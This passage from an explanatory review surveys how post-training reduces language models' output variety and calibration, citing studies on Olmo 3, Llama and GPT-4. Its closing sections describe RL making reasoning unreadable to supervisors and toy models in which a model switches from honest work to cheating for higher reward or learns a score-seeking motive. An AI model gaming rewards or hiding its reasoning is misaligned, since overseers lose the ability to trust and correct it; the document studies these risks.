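Suppose the starting model uses two styles equally often, and 55% of people prefer one of them. That preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.2. With a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.05$, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the odds become $e^4$, or about 55 to 1, so the model uses the preferred style 98% of the time. When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the summaries became both worse and less varied, although in theory a stronger penalty should preserve more variety.

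*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides the most useful comparison of the stages. The researchers studied three versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Think and Instruct went through SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and finally RLVR. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to RL. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the average over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

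| Version | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Variety left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

SFT removed the most variety, and RL had little effect on average. The Think version's SFT examples all came from two teacher models, which probably explains its steep drop. The Instruct version started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint and went through more SFT on examples from more sources, which made up a median of 40% of the loss. We can't tell whether the new examples restored the base model's variety or added their own.

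The RL-Zero figure may understate RL's effect, because these models had not learned much. They solved 50 to 61% of a set of school word problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. RL could also make answers much less varied on the tasks it rewarded. On the same word problems, the Instruct version's RL stage removed 37% of the base model's variety.

Post-training is meant to cause much of this narrowing, since a model that stops making varied mistakes will give less varied answers. Karouzos and colleagues isolated this effect by measuring variety again using only the correct answers. On one coding test, less than 10% of the loss of variety remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. On mathematics, 57 to 64% remained, and on a test of following instructions, 83% remained.

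The right trade between variety and quality is harder to judge for tasks without correct answers. In story writing, the measure of variety fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the finished Think and Instruct models, but a language model judge rated their stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. The post-trained models are probably better for someone who wants a single story, but many of the stories would be similar if someone asked for a hundred.

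Different measures of variety also give different results. The Think model's stories used a wider range of word sequences than the base model's, but their meanings were more alike. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished answers, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently. Blaming one training stage for a loss of variety on the basis of one measure is therefore risky.

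### Randomness and originality

Narrowing a model's range of answers makes it worse at tasks that require unpredictability. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with several post-trained versions. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favoured 7. By a standard measure, their choices were roughly ten or more times as far from uniform as the base models'. The base models also chose 7 most often, so post-training exaggerated an existing bias.

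They also had the models play rock paper scissors and a version of hide-and-seek against a program that knew how likely the model was to make each move. In hide-and-seek, a player that chooses among the seven hiding places at random is found one time in seven, while a player that hides in one place 60% of the time is found 60% of the time. The table shows the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost, after each stage of one recipe, Tülu 3.

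| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| After SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| After DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| After RL | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

SFT and DPO again caused most of the drop. The final stage, RLVR, never accounted for more than about 5 points. A model that can run code could choose its moves with a random-number generator, so the drop matters little for these games. It could matter more in bargaining, where a model may need to be unpredictable without being told to.

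In a small contest judged by people, the base models wrote the most original poems, while the post-trained models tended to write more pleasant ones. This is closer to what people mean by creativity, but the judges also considered other qualities, and a strange poem can be original without being good.

### Variety between people and between models

A model can give varied answers without representing different points of view. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tried to measure conceptual diversity, the differences between individuals' concepts. They used an experiment in which people twice named the colour they most associated with a word. If you choose yellow for "optimism" both times and I choose blue both times, we probably have different associations, but if each of us switches between the two, the variation is more like noise.

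The researchers simulated 150 people with each model, for example by giving it a different personal description each time, and asked questions about 199 words. Their score is higher when individuals differ more from one another relative to how inconsistent each individual is. Humans scored 15.82, and no model came close. Models trained with RLHF, or with similar training on an AI's preferences, generally scored lower than models without it, with an estimated effect of −0.495.

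A further test used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. From the answers, the researchers estimated the probability that a group holds more than one version of a concept. Among people, this probability was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. In the simulated groups, training on preferences lowered the probability by about 8 percentage points.

These results come closest in this research to showing a loss of concepts, but they don't establish one. Most of the comparison models had already been through SFT and also fell short of people, so preference training can't explain the whole shortfall. In some pairs, the two models had also been fine-tuned differently before preference training. A model that role-plays 150 people badly may still represent the concepts those people would use.

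Different companies' models can also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests from real users, sampled 50 answers to each, and scored the answers' similarity on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82. The researchers did not compare training stages, but they suggest shared data or training on other models' outputs as possible causes.

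*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures exaggerate the effect. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, which makes 0.8 look extreme. But answers that express different ideas in response to the same request typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, because they share a subject and a format. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

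Neither study compared the models with people. The original study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. When Schaeffer and colleagues checked answers from 43 of its models, 90% compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, so the models may have learned it from human writing in pretraining. We would need to know how many people give the same answer before attributing the models' similarity to post-training.

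### Whether the missing views are gone

Rewording a request can bring back some variety. Schaeffer and colleagues made several changes to a request, including telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The share of classifiable answers expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

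Dierking and colleagues tested whether a model can still express a view that training has discouraged. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each reflecting one side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained models to favour one side, using SFT, RLHF or DPO, and then explicitly asked them for the other.

At first the models could argue either side on request. With enough training, they gave the favoured answer whichever side the researchers asked for. All three training methods had this effect, so it isn't specific to RL. The effect also appeared on subjects left out of training, which suggests that the models had learned to favour a value and not just particular answers. The models could argue for the other side in their own words for longer, but this ability eventually declined too.

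In most failures, the models could not identify which answer matched the requested view, even when asked only to recognise it, so they were not simply persisting with a different answer. Taken alone, this result could reasonably suggest that training had erased the concept.

But Dierking and colleagues took Llama models that SFT had narrowed in this way and briefly trained them to match answers with views. On new questions, both recognition and the ability to follow the requested view rose from near zero to over 90%. The models still mostly favoured the trained side when nobody specified one. The quick recovery suggests the models had kept the concepts but stopped using them properly. The new training closely resembled the final test, so some of the recovery may have come from practising that kind of question.

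Developers can also build variety into the training objective. The same researchers propose rewarding a model for good answers while penalising it if the mix of views across its answers departs from a chosen target. In early tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this strengthened the rewarded view on one cultural difference and brought the mix on another closer to its target. Someone still has to choose the target, which requires a judgement about values as well as training.

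### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model answers 100 questions with 70% confidence, about 70 of the answers will be right. A model that got only 50 right would be overconfident. Calibration is different from accuracy, because a model that is right only half the time is still calibrated if it is always 50% confident.

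On a multiple-choice question, we can read the model's confidence from the probability it gives to each letter. For open questions, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) samples several answers and groups them by meaning. If seven of ten answers are Paris, the model is 70% confident in Paris.

Pretraining encourages calibration because misplaced confidence raises the loss. Say a model gives one of two answers a probability of 70% on questions where that answer is correct 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673, without the model learning any new facts. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should find easy improvements like this one, as long as the model can predict which answer it will give before it starts writing.

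Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong score instead favors always giving the likelier answer. If the same model samples its answers in proportion to the true 60% and 40% chances, it is right 52% of the time. If it always gives the likelier answer, it is right 60% of the time and gets more reward. But its repeated answers are then identical, so by the sampling measure it is 100% confident and only 60% accurate. The model could still represent its uncertainty internally, but its choice of answers would no longer show it.

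The best-known example of post-training worsening calibration is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice exam questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the post-trained model was clearly less well calibrated. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of RLHF research, describes this as a more general risk, because RLHF shifts probability towards answers that were already likely.

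Post-trained models differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar level of confidence. This compares two different models, so it can't show what post-training did to either.

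Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but post-trained models were not reliably calibrated in any style of answer tested. The researchers attribute this to training on preferences, and a model that had only been through SFT was better calibrated than one that had also been through DPO.

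Base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned at length before answering. This fits the explanation, since a model may be unable to predict its answer before working through the problem. Some of a reasoning model's poor calibration could therefore come from the reasoning format rather than from RLVR, so a fair comparison would have the base model reason at length too.

Developers may be able to correct a model's confidence after post-training. *DiCal* (2026) proposes a way to recalibrate the model without changing its parameters. Recalibration would make the confidence figures more useful, but wouldn't by itself show whether the model had kept the information needed to judge its own answers.

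### Human characters and unreadable reasoning

One informal account of language models explains why post-training might narrow them without erasing much. The pretraining text includes writing by tabloid columnists, patient tutors and rude forum users, and a model has to predict all of it. We can think of the base model as a collection of predictors, one for each kind of writer, with the prompt determining which is most active. This picture is useful, though the real network probably has no such separate parts.

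On this account, SFT on helpful answers makes the tutor more likely to appear and the rude forum user less likely, though the model can still predict both. RLHF does the same, perhaps more strongly, because a single quality rating does little to encourage several kinds of good answer. Light RL on mathematics might make a character who checks each step more likely. The loss of variety and the quick recovery of discouraged views both fit this account.

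Heavy RL might not keep a model's reasoning human-like. A score for the final answer doesn't depend on whether a person would have reasoned the same way. If some strange shorthand leads to more correct answers, RL will reinforce it, and the model's reasoning could drift away from anything in human text. People who supervise a model by reading its reasoning would then lose an important source of evidence about what it is doing.

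There is some evidence that RL makes reasoning less human-like. DeepSeek reported that the reasoning of R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL, was often hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the company first used SFT on readable examples and later added a reward for keeping to one language, though the reward slightly lowered performance. So RL can make reasoning less readable, and developers can counteract this. But bilingual people also switch between English and Chinese, so the language mixing is weak evidence of an alien way of thinking.

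After a more ordinary RL run, the reasoning can stay close to the base model's. Zhang and colleagues got most of RL's improvement by changing about 4% of a small base model's tokens, though this doesn't show what much longer RL would do. Readability is also an imperfect test, because a model could write clear, human-sounding reasoning that has little to do with how it reaches its answer.

### How the starting point steers reinforcement learning

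Geodesic, an AI safety research group, uses simple mathematical models to show why the model's state before RL might matter. In the simplest one, a model chooses among three behaviours, and each training step changes the parameter $\theta_i$ that controls behaviour $i$ by an amount proportional to

$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the behaviour's probability, $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the current average reward. If two behaviours earn the same reward, the probability of the more common one increases more.

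For example, suppose behaviours A and B both earn a reward of 1 and start at 20% and 10%, and the model fails the other 70% of the time. If training only removed the failures, A would end at 67% and B at 33%. Under Geodesic's rule, by the time failures fall to 1%, A has risen to about 92% and B has dropped below 7%. B became rarer, despite earning the same reward, because it started out less common. This could explain some of the lost variety among correct answers.

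Real training uses a limited number of attempts, so chance also affects the result. When Geodesic started two equally good behaviours at the same probability, the one the model happened to try more often early on tended to take over.

A model's starting behavior matters less when some behaviors get more reward than others. Geodesic considers a model that can do a task honestly, for an average reward of 0.8, or cheat, for a reward of 1. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model learns the honest method first, but it switches to cheating with enough further training. Similarly, human-like reasoning should persist if it gets as much reward as the alternatives, because it starts out far more common, but enough RL could replace it with something unreadable that gets more reward.

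In the last of these models, a motive to help the user and a motive to earn a high score lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour on unfamiliar tasks. Both earn the same reward, so whichever motive is more common at the start comes to dominate, and progress during training looks the same either way.

Geodesic says these models don't prove that language models behave this way. Each of these models has only one task and three options, while a language model learns many tasks with shared parameters. But if the models are roughly right, RL would amplify some of what pretraining and SFT left in a language model, including traits nobody meant to reward. A developer who wanted to preserve a trait would then need to make it common before RL begins and make sure no competing trait earns more reward.
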